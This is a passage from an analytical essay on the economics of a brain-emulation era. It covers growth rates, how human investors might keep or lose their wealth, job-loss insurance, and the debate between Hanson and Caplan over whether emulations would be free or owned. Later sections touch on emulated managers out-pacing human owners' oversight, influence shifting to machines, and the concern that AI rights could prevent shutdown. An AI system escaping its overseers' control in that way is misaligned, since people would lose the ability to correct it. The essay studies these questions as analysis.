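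The industry figures also show why the monthly estimate is too short. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, from Binder's more technical series, calculates how long each industry's capital takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything it buys from other industries. Machine-tool makers need about four weeks, in line with Hanson's figure. Oil and gas extraction needs nearly six weeks, and electricity from today's solar panels needs about 19 months. Growth depends on all these industries at once, so the whole economy would take about seven months to double on fossil fuels and 17 months on solar power, even with factories running as hard as in an emergency.

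Construction adds further delay. Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up* reports that a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and over two years in most Western countries. If the economy doubled every month, it would be 64 times larger by the time a factory that took six months to build opened. Monthly doubling would require builders to finish factories in weeks.

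Better technology could remove some of these limits. The same part of the series describes a solar power system with thin panels built to last only a year. The system, including the factories that make it, could double in ten days to a month. The design relies on decades of engineering progress, and the estimate covers only energy. Robots and computer chips have longer supply chains that are harder to analyse. Emulations running at 1,000 times human speed could do decades of design work in a few weeks, but they would still need calendar time to build and test their designs. The economy might therefore reach monthly doubling late in the era, after a slower start. Hanson's assumption that it doubles monthly from early on has much less support.

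### Models in which scarce tasks hold back growth

Economists who expect slow growth from AI usually argue that some human tasks will remain essential. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks "weak links". In Hanson's models, by contrast, more of one kind of work can always partly make up for a shortage of another. If two tasks count equally and machines do a hundred times more of one, output rises tenfold. With weak links, output might not even double, because the other task limits it.

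Jones and Tonetti used this idea to explain past growth. They estimated that American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 if they had automated no further tasks after 1950, even with the same improvements in machines. The estimate relies on asking ChatGPT how many tasks businesses automated each year, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement".

In their simulations of the future, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI follows past patterns. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, when machines take over the last human tasks. Jones (2026) likewise argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only once machines have removed the vast majority of weak links.

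Other researchers expect this to happen sooner. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) notes that growth reaches 13% in 2040 in the fastest scenario, but predicts at least 30% because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones considers. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's work with a model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

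Emulations would largely settle this disagreement, since humans would likely remain a bottleneck only in physical tasks. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, when computing power grows without limit, humans keep a role only if some essential physical task is infinitely costly to automate. It is hard to think of a task that a skilled person can do but that an emulation of that person, given a good enough body, could never do. The slow path that Jones and Tonetti simulate mostly reflects a forecast of how long full automation will take. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* calls the usual prediction of slow growth "implicitly a prediction that full automation will not happen".

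Even a few tasks that were hard to automate could limit growth if the economy expanded as fast as Hanson expects. Binder argues that if humans still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. That would leave more than four years to automate the last task if output doubled every year, but less than five months if it doubled every month.

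### What slower growth does to human investors

The household that lost $60,000 a year in wages still has shares paying $10,000 a year. Those dividends have to grow sevenfold to restore its old income of $70,000. The table assumes that dividends grow as fast as the economy and that the household keeps all its shares.

| Doubling time | Basis | Time until dividends reach $70,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Hanson's book | 3 months |
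| 18 months | Hanson's growth model | 4 years |
| 20 months | Binder, with half of output reinvested | 5 years |
| 27 months | Hanson's growth model with some human-only jobs | 6 years |
| 16 years | Hanson's growth model without machine workers | 45 years |

In Hanson's book, a household with some savings has a difficult few months, or several difficult years in the slower versions of the scenario. It could sell shares to cover the shortfall. If the economy doubled at least every two years, the household would still end each year richer than it began, but at today's growth rates it would run out of shares in under four years. A household with $20,000 in shares would run out within months in any of these cases except monthly doubling.

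The effect of slow growth on human income also depends on its cause. If the economy grows slowly because some jobs still need humans, those jobs pay well. In the January 2026 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti simulated a future in which machines never learn a few tasks. Growth eventually slows to the rate at which humans improve, and wages rise to 100% of income, the opposite of what Hanson predicts. But if growth is slow because power stations take years to build or governments restrict construction, there may still be enough emulations to push wages below what a human can live on, while dividends grow slowly. Households with little capital would do worst in that case.

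Binder expects growth to be slow in the first years. Today's economy has few robots, and the machine tools to build more are scarce, so overall production would take several years to double. Meanwhile, investors would bid up the prices of machinery and construction work, and physical goods would get more expensive. Factories might even hire more people for a while. Office workers could therefore lose their wages just as prices rose and before their investments had grown much.

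If the economy grew more slowly, human owners would also have to hold on to their property for longer. Hanson expects the era to last a year or two, or 12 to 24 doublings of the economy at one a month. If the economy instead doubled every 18 months, the same growth would take 18 to 36 years. Emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would experience that as 18,000 to 36,000 years. They might run more slowly, though, because Hanson derives their speed partly from how quickly jobs become obsolete, and jobs would last longer in a slower economy.

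Slower growth gives people with few assets more time to save from their wages and buy shares. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, study when this opportunity closes. Early on, automation needs workers' savings to help pay for new machines. It reaches "breakaway" when savings from the income of capital and artificial workers can pay for further automation without human workers' savings. In their model, investors who look ahead start relying less on workers' savings while those savings are still useful, because they expect wages to shrink. After breakaway, a household that has lost its wages and owns no shares has nothing to invest.

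## How human owners could keep or lose their wealth

Humans could lose most of their share of the world's wealth, and many could run out of money, even if nobody takes their property by force or by law throughout the emulation era. Much depends on what they own when growth begins and how much of it they spend.

### How the money reaches human owners

Copies like the contract lawyer's would repay the loans that bought their computers. In 1994, Hanson thought that a large part of all emulation wages could go to lenders if emulations competed hard enough and the law did not restrict investors too much. If the law allowed it, for example, lenders might refuse credit to a copy if any other copy in its clan had deliberately defaulted, or they might lend to the clan as a single borrower.

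Other owners would keep the computers and rent them out. At 5% interest, the $1,000 computer from Hanson's growth model would rent for about $400 a year, but only $50 of that is income. The other $350 replaces the value the computer loses, and an owner who spends it ends the year with less capital. The owner of an emulation's hardware could therefore receive almost all of the emulation's wage and still make only a modest profit. Interest rates would probably be much higher in a fast-growing economy. At 50%, the same computer would rent for $850, of which $500 would be income.

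Emulation cities also need land, power and cooling, so people who own suitable sites would collect rent. At first this rent would be a small share of total income. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay about full automation by AI and robots, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel estimate that natural resources earn about 5% of world income. They expect that share to rise only when solar panels and robot factories begin to fill the world.

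The remaining profits would go to shareholders in the firms that make computers, lend to emulations or train them. If the law treated emulations as property, people could also own them. According to *Superintelligence 17*, Bostrom concludes that capital would earn all of the income, but he counts the machines themselves as capital. Free emulations would receive their wages first, and human owners would receive the money only when the emulations paid their rent and debts.

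### Preparing while wages last

Most people's largest asset is their ability to work, which emulations would make nearly worthless. In 1994, Hanson therefore advised readers to spread their wealth across mutual funds, real estate and other assets, and to look for ways to sell part of their future wages. He advised anyone who could not do this to save more.

Suppose a worker expects to earn $60,000 a year for 35 years. At 5% interest, a tenth of those wages is worth about $98,000 today. The worker could exchange that tenth for $98,000 of shares in a global fund and pay the buyer $6,000 a year. If emulations took the job after five years, the buyer would have received only $30,000 and the worker would keep the fund. Because the buyer carries this risk, the price would fall as emulations came to look more likely, and workers would get the best terms while few people were worried.

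Hanson warned that tax laws encourage people to put much of their wealth into a single house, and that people who could diversify might choose not to, then demand that politicians fix their mistake. In a later interview, reported in Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*, he recommended stocks, real estate and intellectual property.

Real estate is the doubtful part of this advice. According to UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026*, the home is the largest single asset for most people with up to $5 million. Trammell and Patel argue that a cheap house is less likely to gain from automation than almost any other asset, because it plays no part in making computers, robots or energy. The very rich might compete for the world's most beautiful beach, but not for the million or so family homes around Kansas City. Most of a house's value comes from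 the building and its closeness to other people, rather than from the land itself. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. A house without a mortgage would still save its owner rent, but it would not replace a salary.

### The arithmetic of the human share

Let s(t) be the human share after t years. Let r be the yearly return on human wealth, c the fraction of that wealth that humans spend each year, and g the growth rate of all wealth. Without wages, human wealth grows at r − c, so

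s(t) = s(0) · e^((r − c − g)t)

If humans earn 50% a year on their wealth and spend 5% of it, their wealth grows by 45% a year. If total wealth also grows by 45%, as output does in Hanson's growth model, the human share stays constant. If humans earn only 40%, their share halves about every seven years. Their wealth still grows by 35% a year, so they are eleven times richer by the time their share has halved.

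If humans own everything, their spending alone does not reduce their share of wealth, because total wealth grows no faster than theirs. Their share falls only if someone else also accumulates wealth. Emulations on subsistence wages have little to save, but Hanson expects competition to favour clans that invest well. If such a clan earned the same 50% and spent only 1% of its wealth, its fortune would double relative to human wealth about every 17 years. A clan that started with almost nothing would need many such doublings to own a significant share, so differences in thrift would reduce the human share slowly.

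In 1994 Hanson told people who did not want many copies of themselves to expect "a rich but marginalized lineage". When the book later described humans as marginal, Caplan objected at Econlib that the owners of most of the world's assets can hardly be marginal. His objection is fair for the start of the era, when humans own nearly everything, but Hanson's phrase fits the later years better if human returns lag behind.

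The formula treats c as fixed, but the fraction a household spends depends on how rich it is. A household that spends $60,000 a year gets richer only if its returns exceed $60,000. The wealth it needs therefore depends on the rate of return:

| Yearly return | Wealth needed to cover $60,000 a year |
|---|---|
| 5%, typical of a good year today | $1.2 million |
| 50%, as in the example above | $120,000 |
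| About 830%, when wealth doubles monthly | $7,200 |

Small differences around these thresholds grow quickly. At a 50% return, a household that starts with $110,000 runs out of money after five years, while one that starts with $130,000 and spends the same amount has about $240,000. Cutting spending for the first year or two could therefore matter more than any later choice of investments.

### The cost of moving late

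Suppose two investors each own $100,000 of old assets, which hold their value but do not grow, while new assets double every month. The first investor switches to new assets at once and has $200,000 a month later. The second switches after that month, still with $100,000. Both fortunes then double monthly, so the second investor always has half as much as the first. A six-month delay would leave the second investor with one sixty-fourth as much. If the new assets doubled every 18 months, a one-month delay would cost only 4% and a six-month delay about 21%.

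Selling a house, settling an estate or changing the rules of a pension fund often takes longer than a month. Emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would experience nearly three years in one human day. A commenter on *Uploads Economics 101*, a forum post about a Hanson video, imagined even faster emulations that live 500 years in a month. If a human investor waited two weeks to cash out, those emulations would experience more than two centuries.

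If the slow investor sold to a quicker human, wealth would pass from one human to another, and the human share would stay the same. Speed would also matter less than the example suggests if traders expected the boom. The price of a computer factory would jump as soon as they understood what it would earn, and the gain would go to whoever already owned it. An investor who had held a broad fund for years would collect that gain without reacting. Hanson's advice to diversify early therefore protects slow humans from most of this danger, as long as the valuable firms already exist and the fund can buy their shares.

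### New firms and faster managers

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that human owners in an AI economy mostly would not keep their wealth. Millidge compared them with the landowning aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which owned most of the capital of its time and controlled politics. Because factories and railways needed huge investments, aristocrats looked well placed to own the new economy, but within one or two centuries they had become minor figures.

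In Millidge's account, new kinds of capital displaced land because they earned much more and owners could expand them much further. An industrialist could borrow enough for one factory, use its profits to build the next, and never sell a large stake to outsiders. Landowners could have sold their estates and invested in industry, but most of the growth came from new firms that no existing fund would have contained. Today's index funds likewise miss most start-ups. Trammell and Patel report that private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. They attribute the change mainly to the growing value of ideas and technology, which small investors cannot assess from outside.

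Millidge concludes that the original owners' share shrinks geometrically if newcomers capture even 1% of value in each economic generation, and that today's incumbents will probably keep less than half. The table applies this to twelve doublings of the economy, about the shortest era Hanson expects. It assumes newcomers take a fixed share of the growth that human-owned capital would otherwise have earned, and it ignores human spending.

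| Part of the growth that newcomers keep | Human share after 12 doublings | Human wealth, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 3,900 times |
| 20% | 28% | 1,200 times |
| 50% | 3% | 130 times |
| 100% | 0.02% | unchanged |

Even if newcomers kept half of the growth, humans would end up 130 times richer while owning 3% of the world. Millidge accepts this and expects humans with capital to live far better than people do now. The argument is about who controls the economy, and it gives strong reason to doubt that humans would keep a large share.

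Emulations could accumulate little wealth by working, because competition would hold their wages close to their running costs. They could accumulate much more by founding firms. Emulated founders would know their industries from years of subjective experience, while most human investors would struggle to follow what the firms did. But an emulation business would need computers, power stations and buildings from the start, so it would have to raise more outside capital than a website does, which would give human investors a larger stake.

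Human owners would also depend on emulated managers, because nobody thinking at human speed could run a company in such an economy. Millidge points out that managers already know far more about their firm than shareholders do and care more about it, while investors with small stakes in many companies have little reason to watch any one of them. An emulated manager could spend a subjective year drafting a contract in under nine hours, and the owner would have only an evening to read it. Rival managers could check each other's work at the same speed, but the owner would have to choose and pay them. A bad contract would lower r in the share formula even if nobody broke the law.

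### Why initial shares might last

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, gave a reason in 2014 to expect the opposite of what Millidge predicts. In the simplest model of wealth, whoever controls resources today controls what those resources produce, so someone who owns 1% of the world and reinvests everything keeps that 1% indefinitely.

Christiano calls this model untenable for today's world because the most important resource is people, and nobody can own the next generation. Someone who owns 1% of the world's capital receives only about 0.3% of the world's output, since most output goes to wages. Governments tax that income, and the owner eventually dies and leaves the fortune to heirs and managers whose values differ somewhat from the owner's. Machine intelligence could remove most of these obstacles. The owner of 1% of capital would also own 1% of the machine workers, and a machine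 manager that shared the owner's values could look after the fortune indefinitely.

Emulations fit this argument only partly, because their builders cannot write values into them. An owner could hire an emulation of a trusted friend as a manager and reload the same saved copy every morning to stop its loyalties from changing. But the emulation would lose whatever it had learned the day before.

Christiano also considered whether windfalls might go to whoever is looking for them, which resembles Millidge's point about newcomers. Christiano answered that a machine looking for windfalls is one more kind of capital, so the owner of 1% of everything would own 1% of those machines too. That works for machines that somebody owns, but a free emulation would keep any windfall it found. Millidge's prediction therefore suits free emulations better, and Christiano's suits workers who belong to their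 investors. Christiano thought it plausible, though far from certain, that initial shares would last, and warned that influence might shift to the machines during the transition.

### Inequality among human owners

Humans as a group could grow very rich while most of them gained little. UBS estimates that the average American adult has about $696,000 in wealth and the median adult about $69,000. Shares, the asset most likely to gain value, are even more concentrated than wealth overall. Trammell and Patel report that the richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares and the poorer half own 1%.

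Trammell and Patel measure the likely effect on inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone has the same amount and one when a single person has everything. The coefficient for American incomes before redistribution is now 0.42. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, it would rise to 0.75, the figure for wealth. Trammell and Patel suggest something like 0.95 with the mix that people actually own. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

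In the past, wages limited inequality of wealth. When the rich accumulated more machines, each machine earned less because there were too few workers to use it, and the workers' pay rose. Once factories can make workers, this limit disappears, and small differences in saving compound indefinitely. If two families both earn 50% a year, and one spends 2% of its wealth while the other spends 10%, the first family's fortune doubles relative to the second's about every nine years. Richer families may also earn higher returns, since they can pay for better advice and buy into private firms.

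Trammell and Patel conclude that without heavy taxes on capital, almost everything would eventually belong to the heirs of the people who were richest at the start, and among them to those who saved most. In a comment on their essay, a reader cited Millidge and objected that the machines would own the capital instead. Both forecasts could hold for a long time, because the human share of wealth could shrink while fewer and fewer humans own it.

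Trammell and Patel advise anyone who wants a noticeable share of future wealth to take unusually large risks, although such an investor would "probably go bust". Hanson's advice to diversify suits a family that only wants to live comfortably. It does not need to keep up with the richest investors, and if it went bust, it would have no wages to start again with.

### People who own little or nothing

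UBS estimates that about 1.6 billion adults, just over 41% of those in the 56 markets it covers, each owned less than $10,000 at the end of 2025. Together they held 0.6% of the wealth in those markets, an average of about $2,000 each. The worldwide number of such adults is higher because the sample leaves out many poor countries. The World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* estimates that the poorer half of the world's population owns 2% of all wealth and the richest tenth owns three quarters. In the United States, about a quarter of people have no wealth or owe more than they own.

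Hanson's main proposal for people who have a job but few assets, described in *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, is insurance that would pay out if machines suddenly took most jobs. One possible definition of this event is a fall in the share of people in the labour force from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years, before a set date. A bank would take units of a global fund of shares, bonds and property and split each one into two claims. One claim becomes a full unit if the event happens, and the other does if it does not. The bank can always pay because it already holds the units.

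Suppose a fund unit costs $100 and investors see a 10% chance that machines will take most jobs before a set date. A claim to the unit if that happens would cost about $10, and a claim to the unit if it doesn't would cost about $90. A worker could buy a hundred of the $10 claims for $1,000. If machines took most jobs by the date, the worker would own a hundred units, worth $10,000 at the original price and much more if the fund had boomed. If they didn't, the worker would lose the $1,000, and the investors who paid $90 would have units worth $100. If investors expected the fund to boom when machines took most jobs, they would charge more than $10 for the worker's claim, because the unit it delivered would be worth more.

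Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1% yearly risk would cost about $300 a year. At fair odds, that buys a single payment of $30,000, which is one year's wages. The amount needed to replace the wage permanently depends on the growth rate. If wealth doubled every month, $30,000 would be enough. At a 50% yearly return, the worker would need $60,000 of cover, at a premium of $600 a year. At 5%, the worker would need $600,000, at a premium of $6,000 a year, or a fifth of the worker's pay.

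The insurance would not help people without an income to pay for it, or children who had not started work. Workers who lost their jobs in a slower decline might get nothing unless they sold their claims early at a good price. The larger problem is that hardly anyone seems to want the insurance. Hanson writes that he knows many people who worry about AI and has not persuaded any of them to pursue the idea. He adds that regulations may forbid selling such claims to workers.

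In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect people to rely mainly on governments for support. They argue that families with even small amounts of capital could retire comfortably, and that taxes would provide for nearly everyone else in rich democracies. Public social spending in these countries has risen over the last century from under 10% of output to between 15% and 35%. If full automation raised American output tenfold and tax revenue kept pace, they calculate, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult over $150,000 a year. All three work at Mechanize, a company that sells to AI developers and says it wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible, so they have a commercial interest in an optimistic conclusion.

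The economy would take a little over three months to grow tenfold if it doubled monthly, but five years in Hanson's growth model. People without savings would need help well before then. Tax revenue might also lag behind output, because wages would disappear and governments generally tax capital income more lightly. Raising taxes on capital gets harder as growth speeds up. Trammell and Patel give the example of an investor with equal amounts in two countries who puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes. The low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital after about a decade at a 5% return, but after only a year at 100%.

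Barnett and colleagues compare future humans with the citizens of Qatar, who make up about 6% of the workforce and can retire at 50 on pensions of at least $5,700 a month. But Qatar reserves most welfare benefits for citizens and gives little to the migrants who do the work. A person without capital in a poor country would have no rich government to support them. Poor countries have grown by bringing modern equipment to underused workers, and Trammell and Patel expect this growth to stop once machines can replace the workers. Hanson warns against relying on local taxes, since a whole region may lose its income at once.

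Charity could cross borders, but *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, a forum essay, estimates that resources would have to grow roughly 70,000-fold before donors could give every person on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. That is about sixteen doublings, which would take 16 months at the growth rate in Hanson's book and 24 years at the rate in his growth model. Donors could prevent starvation much sooner, since a year's food costs far less.

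Bringing each of the 1.6 billion poorest adults in UBS's sample up to $10,000 before emulations arrive would cost about $13 trillion, or only 2.5% of the wealth in the sample. If emulations raised returns to 50% a year, $10,000 would support spending of $5,000 a year indefinitely. At today's returns it would support about $500 a year, so the grant would still help modestly if emulations never arrived. *Superintelligence 17* quotes a proposal for the government to buy every citizen a diversified portfolio of shares at 18 and stop them from selling it for a time. This restriction would matter more without wages, because people who sold their shares and spent the money could not earn it back.

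Any such scheme would have to define who qualifies. Bostrom warns that if every new person or emulation receives resources from a common pool, the population will grow until the pool can support no more. A copy clan could multiply fast enough to exhaust a grant in days, while biological humans could not do so within a few years. Bostrom proposes making parents provide for their offspring, so a clan that wanted another member would have to fund that member's endowment itself.

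## Whether emulations would be free workers or property

If the law let humans own emulations as well as computers and land, the owners could keep everything an emulation earned above its running cost, and no emulation could save money or found a company. If emulations were free, humans would be lenders, landlords and shareholders in an economy where emulations far outnumbered them and also owned property. In blog posts in 2016 and 2017, Hanson and Caplan argued about which outcome is more likely.

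### What ownership would add to human income

Suppose that soon after the first emulations appear, clients still pay $60,000 a year for work that an emulation costing $2,000 a year to run can do. An owner would keep the remaining $58,000. If the emulation were a free worker, it would keep the $58,000 itself, and a human who had lent it $10,000 at 5% would receive $500 a year in interest. Hanson wrote in 1994 that having loyal machines with human-level intelligence would be like owning a hundred slaves as skilled as oneself, which would leave hardly any reason to work.

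The advantage of owning workers shrinks as copies multiply. In the earlier example of a trade with 100,000 trained copies, the wage falls to $2,510, so owning a worker brings in at most $510 a year before the cost of training and supervision. A reader of Hanson's blog commented that if an emulation earns only 0.1% more than it costs to run, supervision that costs 0.1% uses up the whole gain from owning it. Whoever owns the computers collects the rent whether the emulations are free or owned.

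Ownership would have a more lasting effect on the human share. Free emulations could save, invest and start firms, and the human share would shrink as theirs grew, as Millidge predicts. If humans owned every emulation, any wealth an emulation built up would belong to a human. Most humans might still gain little, because a few firms could own the scans of the thousand or so people whose copies do most of the work.

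### Why Caplan expects slavery

Caplan expects a large majority of emulations to be slaves in effect, with little human personality. He argues that empathy evolved mainly to help humans cooperate, so people feel only mild concern for other animals. He thinks most people, and their legal systems, would not regard emulations as human. At the start of the emulation era, humans would choose which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. If neither morals nor law stopped them, they would follow their own interests and copy docile people.

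In a later post at Econlib, Caplan predicted that people would treat emulations worse than animals, more like characters in a video game. Docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend anything on frightening them. Slave owners used to send rebellious slaves to "breakers" who made them obedient. A firm with a library of brain scans could instead copy someone who was already docile.

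Caplan also argues that owners would know more about what emulations can achieve than past owners knew about their slaves. An owner who threatened to execute every worker below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill 90% of them. Past owners could not tell which slaves were lazy and which were doing their best, so harsh quotas led to many pointless punishments, and owners often added rewards such as cash. With emulations, an owner could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, and then demand that every other copy match what they achieved.

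Hanson replied that most people in history were not slaves, even where competition was strong, and that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical work. He thought the best comparison for emulations was the few hundred most productive people alive today, whom pain does not motivate. Caplan answered that those people are free to quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists, who were not, worked frantically and built a bomb quickly because they feared execution if they failed. He agreed with Hanson that Soviet and Nazi camp labour was unproductive, but argued that the camps existed to crush enemies rather than to maximise output.

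The Soviet bomb shows that frightened people can do difficult scientific work, but it is weaker evidence that fear improved their work. American scientists who could resign had built the first bomb at least as quickly, and Soviet spies had passed on details of the American design.

Caplan does not regard this future as a tragedy. He doubts that emulations would be conscious, and if they were not, they would feel no pain. He also expects that humans would be extremely rich and safe.

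### Hanson's review of the slavery literature

Caplan told Hanson to read the economics of slavery, and Hanson summarised what he found in *The Future of Slavery* (2016). He treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate property rights, which owners combined in different ways. Under full control, the owner dictated what the slave did and threatened pain, as on galleys, in silver mines and in cotton fields. Under mixed control, the slave made many decisions and kept some income. This was more common for domestic slaves, for complex jobs and for slaves who could easily escape or do damage. Other owners let slaves choose their own work and home in return for a fixed payment or a percentage of their earnings, an arrangement much like a debt. Some owners sold slaves their freedom.

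Most emulation jobs would be complex, so Hanson expects full control of workers to be inefficient for most of them. Debt would give investors nearly everything slavery could, without damaging workers' motivation. He accepts that full control would suit some jobs in such a large economy. If the law allowed slavery, copies of one productive slave could fill all of those jobs. The extent of slavery would then depend on how much of the work employers could get done more cheaply by force.

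Hanson also argues that slavery was never the normal condition of workers. He puts slaves at about 10% of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South, and at about 0.3% of the world today. Most became slaves through war. Interest rates were usually too high for owners to profit from raising slave children, so slave populations shrank unless new captives arrived. Stronger states, better credit markets and more complex jobs now discourage slavery, while easier monitoring and fewer chances to escape encourage it. Hanson expects all of these trends to continue among emulations. People in past famines sometimes sold themselves or their children, but an emulation short of money could run more slowly instead.

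Some of this history is wrong. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) pointed out that slaves made up at least 25% of the population in every southern state he considered, and 57% in South Carolina. He added that well-developed credit markets helped southern planters buy slaves, so better credit does not necessarily discourage slavery. These corrections do not refute Robin Hanson's point about complex work, but they show that slaves can be a majority where the work suits coercion and the law permits it.

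Caplan explains the same history differently. He thinks artisans and city slaves were treated better because their owners did not know how much these slaves could produce, and domestic slaves were treated better because people feel more sympathy for those they see every day. Neither explanation implies that kindness raised output. He also argues that workers receive a much larger share of what they produce because they can threaten to quit, so a modern slave would earn an owner far more than a free worker would earn an employer.

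The right to quit is worth a lot in pay to today's workers, who earn well above subsistence. In the mature economy, it would be worth little to an emulation, because any other job would also pay about its running cost. The right would be worth most in the early months, when wages were still high. Investors would therefore have the strongest reason to fight for ownership while lawmakers were still deciding the legal status of emulations.

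### What copying changes

Past slave owners had to capture people or raise them for years, and both were expensive. An emulation's owner could make a trained adult in minutes and reload a saved copy if the first one rebelled or broke down. The rarity of slavery in history is therefore weak evidence that it would be rare among emulations.

Copying helps owners less with supervision. Caplan's tests would work well for a task that thousands of copies repeat, but would be much less useful for judging how long a new design ought to take. An owner could give the same new task to ten copies and compare them, but would then pay to run all ten for one result. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, calculated that an owner who checked on ordinary emulations once a day would see them every three or four years as the emulations experience time, about as often as shipowners saw the crews on the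 longest voyages of past centuries. Emulated overseers could check more often, but McCluskey expected them to sympathise with the workers, as human managers do.

Threatening emulations with deletion might also fail to make them work harder if, as Hanson expects, competition favours people who hardly mind a copy's ending. They would still fear pain. Hanson warned in 1994 that torturing an upload need not leave physical evidence, and that someone who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies working as slaves.

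Hanson's best argument against a slave economy is that early scans would destroy the brain, so people would volunteer only if they expected their emulations to be treated as people. Otherwise, he argued at Overcoming Bias, somebody would have to kill them against their will. He expects the volunteers to be highly paid people at the peak of their careers, who could insist on good terms. But his 1994 essay also suggested that many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, whose bodies or brains were frozen after death in the hope of later revival and who could not negotiate. Even a volunteer's contract would protect later copies only if courts enforced it for them.

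### The bet about robot minds

In 2017 Hanson tried to settle part of the dispute by betting on how much sympathy people would feel. He relied on a 2007 survey in which more than 2,000 people compared 13 characters, two at a time, on 18 mental capacities, including planning, memory, joy and embarrassment. The characters included a five-year-old girl, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. For example, respondents judged whether the girl or the chimpanzee was more able to feel pain.

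In *Philosophy Vs. Duck Tests*, Hanson stressed how simple the answers were. One factor, called Experience because it mostly reflected the ability to feel, explained 88% of the variation in how people rated the characters' capacities, and a second, called Agency, explained another 8%. Hanson concluded that people judge minds by adding up many surface clues, and that an articulate, expressive emulation would score highly.

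He offered to bet $10,000 at even odds on the result of a larger survey that would include fictional robots like those in the television series *Westworld* and *Battlestar Galactica*. He predicted that people would rate a robot as something they should avoid hurting if it acted very much like a creature with feelings.

Caplan declined at Econlib. He put little trust in any single academic paper, especially on such an odd topic, and Hanson's interpretation didn't convince him. He also doubted that survey answers would predict behaviour well, since most people who speak up for vegetarianism eat meat. Instead, he offered to bet that no country with more than ten million people would give an AI the right to quit its job, and that the United States would not extend the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, to AIs. Hanson would pay at once, and Caplan would owe him money if either event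 happened while both were alive.

Caplan wrote at Econlib (2017) that the survey's respondents had rated the robot Kismet near zero on Experience, below the dead woman. He offered to bet up to $500 that an emulation would score below 0.6 on a scale from zero to one, where a fetus scores about 0.5. Hanson replied that Kismet could only babble, move its gaze and make faces, so people had probably judged it correctly. He also doubted that any survey would soon include an emulation, because most people have never heard of one. The two did not agree on terms.

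### What later surveys found

Jacobs, Gazzaz and Kingstone (2022), in *Mind the Robot!*, ran a survey close to the one Hanson wanted. They asked people to rate 24 characters, including real and fictional robots, on the ability to act and the ability to feel. Robots as a group scored below humans on both, as Caplan would expect. But scores varied a lot among robots, which supports Hanson's view that "robot" is not a useful category. Ratings also differed by age, and the researchers suggest that acceptance may grow from one generation to the next.

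Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) have since surveyed American adults about their moral concern for 11 kinds of AI, collecting 3,500 responses in 2021 and 2023. Exact digital copies of human brains, which are very close to emulations, received the most concern, averaging 3.33 on a five-point scale. AI characters in video games, Caplan's comparison, scored almost a point lower. This is direct evidence against his claim that people would put the two on the same level.

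The same respondents were much less willing to grant rights. Only 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, and most agreed that AIs should be subservient. According to *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, earlier surveys in the United States, Japan, China and Thailand also generally found that only a minority favoured any legal rights for robots.

People may not treat a being as an equal even if they believe it has a mind. *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) found in six studies with 2,217 participants that most people prioritized humans over animals, even when the animals were described as having equal or greater mental capacities. It is unclear whether people would give a copy of a human mind the same priority as humans or favor humans over it.

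The concern expressed in such surveys also depends on who answers. In 2024 the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to AI, found that people recruited through the website Prolific expressed less moral concern for AI than those recruited by the polling firm Ipsos, even after it adjusted for demographic differences.

Caplan's prediction about the law seems more likely to hold than his prediction about sympathy. Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution* (2026) reports that the historian Yuval Harari called for a worldwide ban on legal personhood for AI and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio warned that legal rights might prevent people from shutting down dangerous systems. Emulations might fare better than other AI, since they would have living relatives and could plead their own case.

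None of these respondents stood to gain from owning an emulation or to lose a job to one. Hanson notes that people rate others' minds lower when they want to avoid blame for mistreating them, as slave owners often did. The surveys therefore make it doubtful that people would start out indifferent to emulations, but they are little help in predicting what lawmakers would do once large fortunes depended on owning them.

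### Whether owners who do no work stay in charge

Caplan thinks humans would remain in control even after they stopped working. On Econlib, he asked readers to imagine that foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90% of the industrial world's financial assets and housing. He argued that nobody would call them marginal, even if none of them ever ran a company, just as nobody pities General Motors' majority shareholders for not assembling cars. Hanson explained that he had described humans as sidelined because people at his talks complained that humans would no longer be at the centre of the action, even when they understood that humans might own most of the economy.

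Hanson and Caplan debated the question in public in 2016. According to Caplan's account at Econlib (2016), Hanson argued that robots would "dominate" the world in the sense of being its most important part, as tractors already dominate farming, and denied that Mark Zuckerberg dominates Facebook. Caplan thought this sense of the word was far too weak. He is right that owners can be in charge without working. But General Motors shareholders can replace the company's directors because courts and police enforce their votes, and in an emulation economy those courts and police forces would probably be staffed largely by emulations.

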